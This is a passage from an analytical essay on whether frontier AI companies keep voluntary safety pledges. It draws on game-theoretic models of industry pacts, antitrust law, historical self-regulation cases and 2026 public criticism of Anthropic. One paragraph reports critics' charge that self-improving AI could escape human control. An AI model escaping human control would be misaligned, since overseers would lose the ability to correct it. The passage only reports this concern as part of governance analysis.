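| Employees speak out | p, through leaks; L and r, through protests and resignations |
| Laws cover some of the same ground | L and r, through penalties; c, because the law may require part of the work anyway |

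The table doesn't show how large these changes are, and some could go in either direction. For example, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI companies decide the scope of their own safety policies. This suggests a low r, but a company that rewrites its policy where customers and staff can see it may still face serious consequences.

The formula for breach is also too simple. It implies that a company would be indifferent between a 10% chance of losing 500 and a 50% chance of losing 100. Gray and Scholz found that the probability and size of penalties affected accidents differently, so a company's response may depend on more than their product.

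The model also leaves out sincere belief, which is a more serious omission. Some managers will keep a safety promise at a loss because they think it is right, or abandon it because they have come to think it is useless. If we counted their convictions as part of b, the model would fit any decision after the fact and so could not be used to predict one.

A company is also made up of people with different preferences. Its safety team may want a delay that its sales team opposes, and the people who know about a danger may not be the ones who make the decisions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran cite a survey of Transocean crews from the weeks before the 2010 BP oil spill. About 46% of respondents felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

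Finally, managers can misjudge the risk, and therefore b, in good faith. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in the AI industry because the industry is young and has many venture-funded start-ups. A company that underestimates a danger may revise a promise it would have kept had it judged the danger correctly, and neither stricter audits nor heavier penalties would correct that mistake.

### Earlier attempts to draw lessons for AI

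Most people who apply the experience of older industries to AI justify the comparison by pointing to a resemblance. *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (Griffin, 2023) bases the comparison on the companies involved. Griffin, a vice president at Mozilla, argues that large technology companies ignored their own rules during the rise of the internet and social media and will probably do so again. Because some of the companies are the same, this comparison is closer than one with chemical manufacturers. But Griffin does not measure how often the companies broke their earlier promises or explain which conditions led them to do so.

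Other papers choose comparison industries by the size of the danger. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI because both could cause catastrophic harm. It also notes that a 1957 US law caps the nuclear industry's liability for radiological damage. Two equally dangerous industries can therefore face different incentives. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) chose aviation and nuclear power because human safety is paramount in both and industry groups helped to improve it.

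Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, bases the comparison on how rules develop. Early airlines adopted safety practices through their associations, and those practices later became the basis of federal regulation. Wildeford thinks AI pledges could follow the same path, but the comparison may fail because aviation had decades to develop its standards and older industries could learn from their disasters. After a dam collapse in Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people in 1911, the state passed its first dam safety law. A large enough AI disaster might leave no chance to apply its lessons. Wildeford also worries that AI companies can withdraw their promises with few immediate consequences, which in the model means a low r.

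The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021) took a more systematic approach. It scored historical cases for their similarity to AI development and used these scores, together with intuition, to select six for closer study, including the efforts of Leo Szilard and other physicists in 1939 and the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. Self-governance seemed more likely when the risks were salient, the field was small and the government looked ready to step in. These factors may help explain why AI companies made pledges, but they don't show whether the companies will keep them, since a company's reasons for making a promise may not last.

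*Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, von Knebel's case study of the chemical industry's code, comes closest to addressing this question because it ends with lessons for AI standards. Responsible Care depended on wide participation, but von Knebel notes that power in AI is so concentrated that it may be better to focus on a few leading developers. Von Knebel also notes that AI standards become outdated sooner because the technology changes faster. An official of the chemical association recommended a review every five to seven years, which would be far too slow for AI. Von Knebel is hopeful that weak early standards can become stronger, as they did in the chemical industry, although the outside audits added there made no detectable difference.

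One difference between AI and older industries could undermine many of these comparisons. A reader responding to *Seeking paid case studies on standards*, an online call for such research, objected that nobody really knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful AI system is safe, while many older industries largely agreed on what safety required. If experts cannot agree on what a safe model is, an auditor will struggle to tell whether a company has broken a promise to release only safe ones. A promise to run a particular test by a particular date is much easier to check, though a model that passes may still be unsafe.

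Trout takes the approach most likely to work across industries, which is to ask what would have to be true for insurers to reduce harm. Other researchers who debate whether insurers make companies safer have mostly collected examples of success and failure. In Trout's account, companies must first have some reason to take too little care, such as having too few assets to pay damages in full or racing their competitors. Insurers must then have the means and the motive to correct the problem, for example by inspecting their clients and charging the careless ones more.

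Trout finds many reasons why frontier AI developers would take too little care, and doubts that the insurance market will correct them by itself. Trout therefore proposes a legal requirement that would encourage the major developers to form a specialised insurer for catastrophes, ideally one that they own jointly. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which might profit from such a requirement, although it did not fund the research. The method does not depend on the proposal, and it is easier to challenge than a claim that AI is "like" nuclear power, because a critic can dispute each condition separately, while it is hard to say what would refute the comparison.

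## Are promises easier to keep when only a few companies make them?

A delay hurts an AI company less if its rivals delay too. The simple model of keeping, breaching and revising treated that harm as fixed, which suits a company acting alone but not a group whose members watch one another. In the data on the older codes, Responsible Care had up to 160 member firms and Climate Challenge had 83, whereas only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models. Any advantage that small groups have in cooperating should therefore apply to these companies.

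### Why small groups cooperate more easily

The classic argument that small groups cooperate more easily comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A company that pays to improve its industry's reputation bears the full cost but receives only a share of the benefit, and that share shrinks as the group grows. Suppose a safety programme costs 20 and improves the industry's reputation by 100 in total. If four equal companies share the improvement, each gains 25, so any one of them would pay for the programme alone. With a hundred equal companies, each gains only 1, so none would pay for it.

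This arithmetic applies only to benefits that companies divide among themselves. A company's gain from avoiding a catastrophe does not shrink when other companies avoid it too. For such benefits, it matters more that, as Olson also argued, members of a small group notice when one of them stops contributing and can respond.

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, compares a possible self-regulatory body for AI with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, and a fraudster like Bernie Madoff could hide among them. A similar body for AI might have only a dozen, which could make cheating easier to see. But Thomas also warns that each member would have outsized political influence, which could make cheating harder to punish.

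### How patient must the companies be?

Economists use a repeated game to work out when the threat of losing future cooperation is enough to prevent cheating. Suppose n companies share a prize worth V every year, each receiving V/n, as long as they all keep a promise, such as testing models properly before releasing them. A company that breaks the promise takes the whole prize once. Cooperation then ends, and for simplicity nobody earns anything afterwards.

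The discount factor, δ, measures how much a company cares about the future. If δ is 0.9, the company values a dollar next year at 90 cents today.

value of restraint = V/n + δV/n + δ²V/n + … = V / (n(1 − δ))

value of defection = V

Restraint pays if the first value is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

A pact among four companies holds only if each has a discount factor of at least 0.75, and the minimum rises to 0.99 for a hundred companies. The discount factor is the weight a company gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. At a discount factor of 0.9, a pact can have up to ten members. The size of the prize doesn't change these limits, because a larger prize raises the value of keeping the promise and the value of breaking it in the same proportion.

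Meeting this condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, since companies that all expect one another to cheat will cheat. They must also agree on what counts as cheating and detect it quickly. If the others take k years to respond, and the defector keeps the whole prize until then, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. With four companies, the threshold is 0.75, so at a discount factor of 0.9 the pact can hold if the response takes two years (0.81) but not three (0.73). A company that skipped a promised test might well escape notice for some time if no outsider could see its records.

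### When one lead could decide the contest

The basic game assumes that a defector's advantage is temporary. In a race it might be permanent, for instance if a company's AI speeded up its own research so much that nobody could catch up. Suppose that a defector also has a chance q of gaining a permanent lead worth W from the following year:

value of defection = V + δqW

Let n be 4, V be 1, δ be 0.9 and W be 10, the value of receiving the whole prize every year for ever. Restraint is then worth 2.5. Defection is worth 1.9 if q is 0.1, so the pact can hold, but 2.8 if q is 0.2, so the pact fails. The pact starts to fail when q rises above one in six.

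| Companies in the pact | Value of restraint | Defection pays if the chance of a permanent lead exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 44% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 17% |
| 8 | 1.25 | 3% |
| 10 | 1 | 0% |

Having few companies still helps, but even a pact between two can break down if gaining a lead once might decide the race. Each company acts on its own estimate of its chances, so overconfidence could be enough to make it defect. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) raises the related problem that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors. It may then think that its winning the race would be good for everyone.

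The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out one strong reason for restraint. If breaking a promise might cause an accident that would ruin the defector along with everyone else, the formula overstates the benefit of defecting. The nuclear industry came close to that situation in 1979.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the utilities that ran US nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Thomas notes that they did this after both direct regulation and insurance had failed to prevent the accident.

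INPO sends a team to inspect each plant roughly every two years. The teams include staff from other utilities, who know where a badly run plant is likely to cut corners. INPO then grades the plant and shows the grades to the industry's chief executives when they meet, but not to the public. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how much the heads of poorly rated plants disliked having their peers see the grades. The grades also affect what a utility pays the industry's mutual insurer.

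Peer pressure alone had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that its operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives left the following year.

Unplanned emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO's contribution is hard to tell because every operator joined, leaving researchers no non-members for comparison, and the regulator tightened its own rules after the same accident. INPO also missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which INPO had been inspecting for two decades, discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's lid.

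Small numbers probably explain little of INPO's success. It had roughly fifty members at first, many more than a pact of frontier AI companies would have. The members' situation mattered more. Another meltdown anywhere might have closed every plant in the country, so each utility had reason to care how the others behaved. Most of them also sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by regulators. A utility that skimped on safety could save money, but it couldn't take its neighbours' customers or gain a permanent lead over them. In the model, q was close to zero. The regulator could also close a plant, and INPO could not.

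### Online platforms and disinformation

The European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation had few of these advantages. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed it in 2018, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later. They promised, among other things, to label political advertising, act against fake accounts and help researchers study disinformation.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, reviewed the code in September 2020. It found that the platforms had become more open about their policies but had applied the code unevenly and incompletely. They lacked common definitions and had supplied too little data for anyone to measure the results. A group of European media regulators had reached similar conclusions that spring. Having so few signatories made it easy to see who was taking part, but the platforms' actions were still hard to check.

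A stricter code followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, though only a few were large platforms. It required detailed reports, but each signatory could choose which commitments to accept. When the first reports came out in February 2023, the Commission singled out Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought four months earlier. Twitter's report was short of data and contained nothing about its commitments to work with fact-checkers. Twitter left the code that May.

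Everyone noticed Twitter's withdrawal, but the other signatories had no way to punish it and little to gain from trying. Instead, a European commissioner, Thierry Breton, warned that Twitter would still have legal obligations. In the repeated game, cooperation collapses after a defection, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok stayed in the code, probably because their restraint had never depended on Twitter's. They had signed largely to satisfy the Commission. In January 2025, when the code was about to gain a formal role in EU law, Google said it would drop the commitments on fact-checking.

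### The case for industry groups

Simpson and colleagues, who studied aviation and nuclear power, are more hopeful about industry groups. They argue that such groups can use companies' expertise and resources to address new risks without overburdening the companies. They draw four lessons from each industry, using incident statistics, case histories and regulatory documents, and turn these into five recommendations for industry groups and two for national regulators.

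Their cases are better evidence of how industry groups can help than of how often they do. They chose industries in which such groups had already been important to safety, and a sample that included the disinformation code might have been less encouraging. Both industries also have regulators who can ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor. Aviation is closer to AI than nuclear power is in one respect, because airlines compete for the same passengers, but no airline expects to win the market permanently by skipping maintenance.

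### What the Frontier Model Forum can do to a member

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its members exchange information about risks and work on common testing methods. This could help them recognise when a rival tests its models poorly, since they would know more about how it tests them.

The Forum has much less power to punish its members. Thomas observes that it has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight, and that xAI is not a member. The Forum could stop sharing information with a company that broke a promise, or ask it to leave. But it cannot fine the company or stop it from releasing a model, and the company would keep its customers and computing power. The chemical distributors that lost their standing were in a much worse position, because their suppliers cared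 about that standing. Forum members scored well on the White House commitments, but there is little reason to credit the Forum's discipline.

A company can also punish its rivals' defections by making its own restraint conditional on theirs. In June 2026 Anthropic said that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such conditional restraint sustains cooperation in the repeated game. Felstead contrasts it with the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause, which no company followed and which gave companies no assurance that their rivals would pause too.

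Anthropic's offer has demanding conditions. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

### Rivals outside the pact

A pact among the leading companies does not bind anyone else. Suppose that each year there is a chance h that an outsider overtakes the members and permanently takes the prize. The members' discount factor for next year's payoffs then falls from δ to δ(1 − h). With four members and δ = 0.9, restraint is no longer worthwhile once h exceeds one in six, even if no member could ever gain a permanent lead.

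More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 calling for an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories thought "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. American developers and policymakers also feared that doing so would hand the lead to China, whose open-weight models were closing the gap.

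Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cause a further problem. If a developer joins a pact after releasing one, a penalty might stop its next release, but the developer cannot recall the copies people already have.

How much outsiders matter depends on what the members promised. A rival several months behind seriously threatens companies that stop training new models for a year, but not companies that delay a release by two weeks to finish their tests. Small groups should therefore find it easier to keep promises about testing and reporting than promises to pause.

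Adding companies to the pact would reduce the danger from those outside it but make the group larger and more varied. In September 2026 Musk proposed that the big American developers and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" test one another's models before release. Rubio-Licht doubts that Chinese developers would be easy to bring in (*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026). The article also quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who says outside testers cannot by themselves change a company's behaviour. Someone must also be able to make the company fix what the testers find.

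### Would a pact be legal?

The condition δ ≥ 1 − 1/n is better known as a test for whether a price-fixing cartel will last. Competition authorities distrust small groups of rivals for the same reason that Olson expected them to cooperate. Five days before the lawsuit described below, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

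Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements to limit output. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause could fall into that category. A company that pauses on its own makes no agreement, so it runs little risk. Several companies could make a pact hold by committing themselves, verifying one another's conduct and penalising defectors, but this would create the evidence a court would need to find an agreement and could make the pact illegal.

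Safety might not be an adequate defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the case rests almost entirely on public statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and two days later Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's statement as an offer and Altman's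 as an acceptance. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* suggests that the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Senators had also tried to add a narrower exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

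Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. For example, the Justice Department could review a plan in advance and tell the companies whether it intended to challenge it. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that suppress competition. Another thought a standards organisation could work within existing law.

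For now, joint promises to slow down carry the most legal risk, and shared tests or incident reports carry much less. This risk gives companies a real reason to avoid strong joint promises, though companies that never wanted to make them can also use it as an excuse.

### The proposed standards body

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning an organisation that would focus on the less risky kind of cooperation. The idea came from a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed a US body, modelled on FINRA, that would test the most powerful models before release and probably get most of its money from the industry. The three companies were discussing the organisation before Amodei's public call for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

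They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). By late September the companies planned to go ahead without the government and launch the body by early 2027, under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they had not set out what enforcement powers it would have.

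The plans include standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an account of The Information's reporting for Chinese readers, the authority would also specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary pledges. That could make it easier to judge whether companies keep those pledges, since vague wording caused much of the disagreement over the White House commitments. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself or leave them to others, including the US government's testing centre.

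Membership was also undecided. The organisers did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models, though the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Starting with three companies makes agreement easier but leaves strong rivals outside. Some people in the industry instead feared that the authority would become a barrier to open-model developers who had no part in writing its rules.

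FINRA's power comes from features the plan omits. By law, every US brokerage firm must belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules. FINRA can fine a firm or bar it from the business. Thomas wants Congress to create an AI equivalent with compulsory membership, arguing that no company would then lose out by investing in safety. Compulsory membership would bring in reluctant American companies such as Meta and remove much of the antitrust risk, but it would not stop a foreign developer from racing ahead.

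Without such a law, an AI company that left the authority could keep selling its models. Leaving would hurt its business only if customers, insurers or governments refused to deal with non-members.

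## Does public attention hold AI companies to their word?

Rivals have little power to punish an AI company that breaks a promise, but the public might be able to. Someone would have to notice the breach, and then someone would have to penalize the company, perhaps by switching to a competitor, selling its shares, resigning or cancelling a contract. In the model of keeping, breaching and revising, p is the chance that the breach is discovered, and L is the loss that follows.

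Watching a company closely achieves little if nobody acts on what they see. In the earlier example, keeping the promise cost the company 300. Suppose journalists would discover a breach nine times out of ten, but the outcry would cost the company only 100. The expected cost of a breach is then 90, which is less than 300, so the company still breaks its promise.

How much a company loses from a scandal also depends on whom people blame. The company bears the whole loss if people blame it by name, but its rivals bear most of the loss if people blame the industry. For example, if a scandal costs each of ten equal companies 50, the total damage is 500, but the company responsible has reason to care only about the 50 it loses itself.

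### When one company's accident hurts the others

Barnett and King measured this shared damage in the chemical industry. They collected 92 accidents from 1980 to 2000, each of which had injured or killed someone, and left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. They then followed the shares of 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each accident. To remove the effect of general market movements, they calculated:

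abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the movement of the whole market

The companies that had the accidents lost about 1% of their value on average. Other companies in the same branch of the industry lost about 0.3% per accident on average before Bhopal, about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and a negligible amount after that.

The improvement arose because accidents at members' own plants did less harm to other companies once the code existed. When an accident happened elsewhere, members' shares were no better protected than non-members'. Companies outside the code therefore benefited from it without joining it.

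Barnett and King think the code worked through communication. Under its first set of practices, companies were to inform their neighbours about risks, and members gave thousands of plant tours. People who already know about a plant's dangers may find an accident there less alarming. This explanation is an inference, because the study did not measure how much members communicated. The estimate for the years before Bhopal is also uncertain, because only about 4% of the observations come from that period. But Barnett and King checked whether memories of Bhopal had faded, and found no significant effect of time since the disaster.

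If they are right, a code can make outsiders less inclined to punish an industry even when its members perform no better than other companies, as with pollution under Responsible Care. A joint AI pledge could likewise reassure investors and politicians before anyone knows whether the companies are keeping it.

Being well known also doesn't protect a company from its rivals' mistakes. Barnett and King cite research which found that, when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. People may know all the leading AI companies by name and still be unable to tell which of them test their models properly.

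### Infant formula and the long boycott

Few industries have had as much hostile publicity as infant formula. In July 1977, American campaigners began a boycott of Nestlé, saying its marketing discouraged breastfeeding in poor countries. The boycott spread to Europe in the early 1980s, and campaigners have since called it off and revived it. In 1981 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted an international code on marketing breast-milk substitutes. The code forbids companies to advertise formula to the public, give mothers free samples or offer health workers gifts for promoting it.

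This code differs from an AI pledge because governments adopted it and were supposed to turn it into law. By 2022, 144 countries had enacted at least some of it. But companies are also supposed to follow its rules whether or not a country has enacted them, and Nestlé says it complies.

*Violations of the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* (Lutter, Hernández-Cordero and colleagues, 2022) combined surveys from eight countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia, mostly conducted between 2016 and 2020. Under the standard design, researchers interviewed ten mothers of young children at each of 33 randomly selected clinics, usually in the country's largest city. They also questioned health workers, visited shops and read product labels.

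Of the 3,124 mothers, 64% had come across promotion of breast-milk substitutes in the previous six months, ranging from 18% in Nigeria to 87% in Chile. About 7% had received a free sample. Researchers found promotions in 63% of 389 shops. The share was above 90% in Mexico, Panama, Thailand and Uruguay, and zero in Nigeria and the Philippines. Company representatives had contacted 21% of the health workers at their clinics.

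Not all of this shows that a manufacturer broke its word. The most common promotion in shops was a price cut, which may have been the retailer's idea. The surveys also counted milks for children up to age three, which the WHO explicitly brought under the code only in 2016. The free samples and clinic visits are stronger evidence that manufacturers broke their word.

Violations are widespread, but nobody knows whether they have become more common. Becker, Zambrano and colleagues (2022), in *Global evidence of persistent violations of the International Code of Marketing*, found 153 studies, 113 of them published since 2010, that reported violations in at least 95 countries. Their review included only studies that reported violations, so it could not have identified a country where companies complied. The rising number of studies may reflect greater interest among researchers.

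All this attention did not end the violations, partly because the people best placed to notice them often could not recognise them. In the Latin American countries Lutter and colleagues covered, more than half of the health workers said they knew nothing of the code. Another reason is that the authorities seldom acted. *Are our babies off to a healthy start?*, a study of 18 European countries, found that 15 had provisions for fining violators, but only Armenia and Turkey had fined any company in the previous three years.

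The boycotters also had limited power over the companies' formula sales. A shopper in Boston could stop buying Nestlé's coffee, but most of the parents reached by the formula promotions were not boycotters. Companies could also move their marketing to places where it was less noticeable. The number of studies documenting violations in digital media rose from five in the 2000s to 44 since 2010, according to Becker and colleagues.

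Nestlé's products still appear often in this research, even though the company has been the boycott's main target for decades. In *Marketing violations involving products that compete with breastfeeding*, an audit of shops in the Brazilian city of Maceió in 2022–23, they accounted for 185 of the 235 cases involving milk and baby food. This doesn't show that Nestlé behaves worse than its competitors, since it may simply sell more of these products.

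The boycott may have achieved more through legislation than through lost sales, since it helped bring about the code that many national laws draw on. In the eight-country study, countries with stronger laws tended to have fewer violations, although the relationship was not statistically significant with so few countries. No comparable survey exists from before 1977, and marketing might have been more aggressive without the campaign.

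### Who watches the AI companies?

The AI industry has many outside observers for its size. Academics score companies' disclosures, METR tracks their safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute grades them, and reporters look for missing documents and quiet policy changes. These observers can easily check whether a company published what it promised, but not whether it ran a test or installed a security measure.

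Companies can also decline to answer reviewers' questions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that five of the nine companies in the institute's latest index answered its survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, and three of those four received failing grades. Not answering may have lowered their grades by leaving the reviewers with less evidence, but the prospect of a bad grade evidently did not persuade them to reply.

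A company has less to fear from critics whom the public distrusts. The institute and several of its reviewers are campaigners, and Mistral objected that the index penalises open models. Other watchdogs are suspected of being too close to the companies. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) describes safety organisations that employ former staff of AI companies and accept free use of the companies' models. Sceptics point to METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic, which had suggested METR as a possible outside evaluator.

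### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

The most prominent public criticism of a single AI company is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety organised, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.

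The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

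In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) lists the organisers' three charges against Anthropic: that it presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, that in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Only the second charge concerns a safety pledge, and it describes Anthropic revising the pledge rather than breaking it.

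The breadth of the coalition drew attention, but it also makes the criticism harder to act on. Restoring the commitment to pause might satisfy Tegmark, but Verdon would presumably oppose any pause. Some signatories also had their own interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on open models, and Igor Babuschkin runs another AI company.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered the charges individually. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, a spokesperson told Nolan (2026) that the company had tried to create a "race to the top" on safety and remained true to its vision. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company had claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" in September, after a departing researcher accused it of gambling with people's lives.

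On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. That promise is broad, but outsiders would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken it, because the company decides how much confidence is enough.

### Have lapses cost AI companies anything?

Investors still bought Anthropic's shares. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company's share sale raised a record $81.3 billion and a private placement raised another $26 billion. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, but closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. AI shares generally had been falling that month, so the statement may not have contributed to the drop.

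Barnett and King's method could help separate the two, but researchers have had little chance to use it on AI companies. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares until November 2026, OpenAI still has none, and Google and Meta earn most of their money outside AI. Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers could at least test how its share price changes after reports of broken promises.

Investors may respond more strongly to promises that a company keeps. Olson reports that global markets dipped in September after four leading AI companies endorsed a possible pause. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that investors would have reason to press Anthropic if safety decisions hurt its profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, is supposed to protect the company's mission from such pressure. The seven founders can dissolve the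 trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them.

Public worry about AI does not reliably predict what customers will do. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, but that complaint is about the whole industry and gives them no particular reason to prefer one company's chatbot. Someone who cancels a subscription in protest may move to a company that has promised less. There seems to be no clear case of an AI company losing many customers or a large contract because it broke a safety pledge.

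Business customers have other priorities too. Olson notes that some American companies use Chinese open models to save money, although no Chinese developer ranked among the top four in the Future of Life Institute's index. A business that wants to summarise invoices may consider a developer's plans for preventing a catastrophe irrelevant.

Anthropic's clearest loss so far is goodwill among people who work on AI safety. Most of its early employees came from this group, and some people in the group now protest outside its offices. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Losing this goodwill could make it harder for Anthropic to hire people who care strongly about safety, but the company now has more than 5,000 employees and depends on such people less than it did at the start.

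### Does attention punish companies for promising more?

Anthropic ranked first in the institute's index, but it was still the target of the November statement. The organisers acknowledged that its rivals were also racing to build self-improving AI. They singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". Its safety claims exposed it to the charge of abandoning them, which a company that had never made such claims could not have faced.

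Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its stance on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). However, companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Critics might also have chosen Anthropic because it was one of the leading developers and was about to make the largest share sale in history. Campaigners often choose a famous target even when others behave just as badly. Barnett and King mention the protests against Nike and Starbucks, whose suppliers' working conditions were no worse than those of their rivals' suppliers, and in some cases better.

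Criticizing companies only when they break safety pledges can discourage them from making any. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pledge is worth 50 to a company because it attracts staff and customers. There is a 30% chance that the company will later want to abandon the pledge, and it would then lose 200 from the criticism. The expected loss from criticism is 60, so the company does better to promise nothing. If critics also imposed a loss of 20 on companies that made no pledge, promising would become the better choice, with an expected net loss of 10 instead of 20.

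An index can impose that penalty by grading every company on the same indicators, whatever each has promised, whereas criticism of hypocrisy affects only companies that have claimed to be good.

### When companies have responded to criticism

Public attention has sometimes changed what AI companies do. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a report on its safety tests. Critics pointed out that Google had promised such reports in the White House commitments. Google said the release was experimental, and published a short report about three weeks later.

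Another case involved contract terms that barred departing employees from criticising the company. OpenAI dropped its terms in May 2024, within days of press reports about them. Anthropic had used similar terms and dropped them only after the criticism of OpenAI, according to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a summary of a critic's forum post. If that account is right, the scandal at OpenAI improved Anthropic's conduct, as one would expect when companies share a reputation.

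Tegmark also told Axios that the institute's index was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and that more than half the companies now took part in its survey, after showing little interest at first. He chairs the institute, and outsiders cannot check what companies discuss internally, but the increase in participation is evidence that some of them care about their grades.

These problems were easy to fix. Google had presumably tested its model already and only needed to write up the results, which it might have done eventually without criticism. Promises to pause are much harder to keep, and public attention has had much less effect on them. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed such promises, and accused them of "moving the goalposts". None of the four seems to have restored its original promise, although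 Anthropic says it would expect to pause if its rivals verifiably did the same.

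## What counts as keeping a promise that the company can rewrite?

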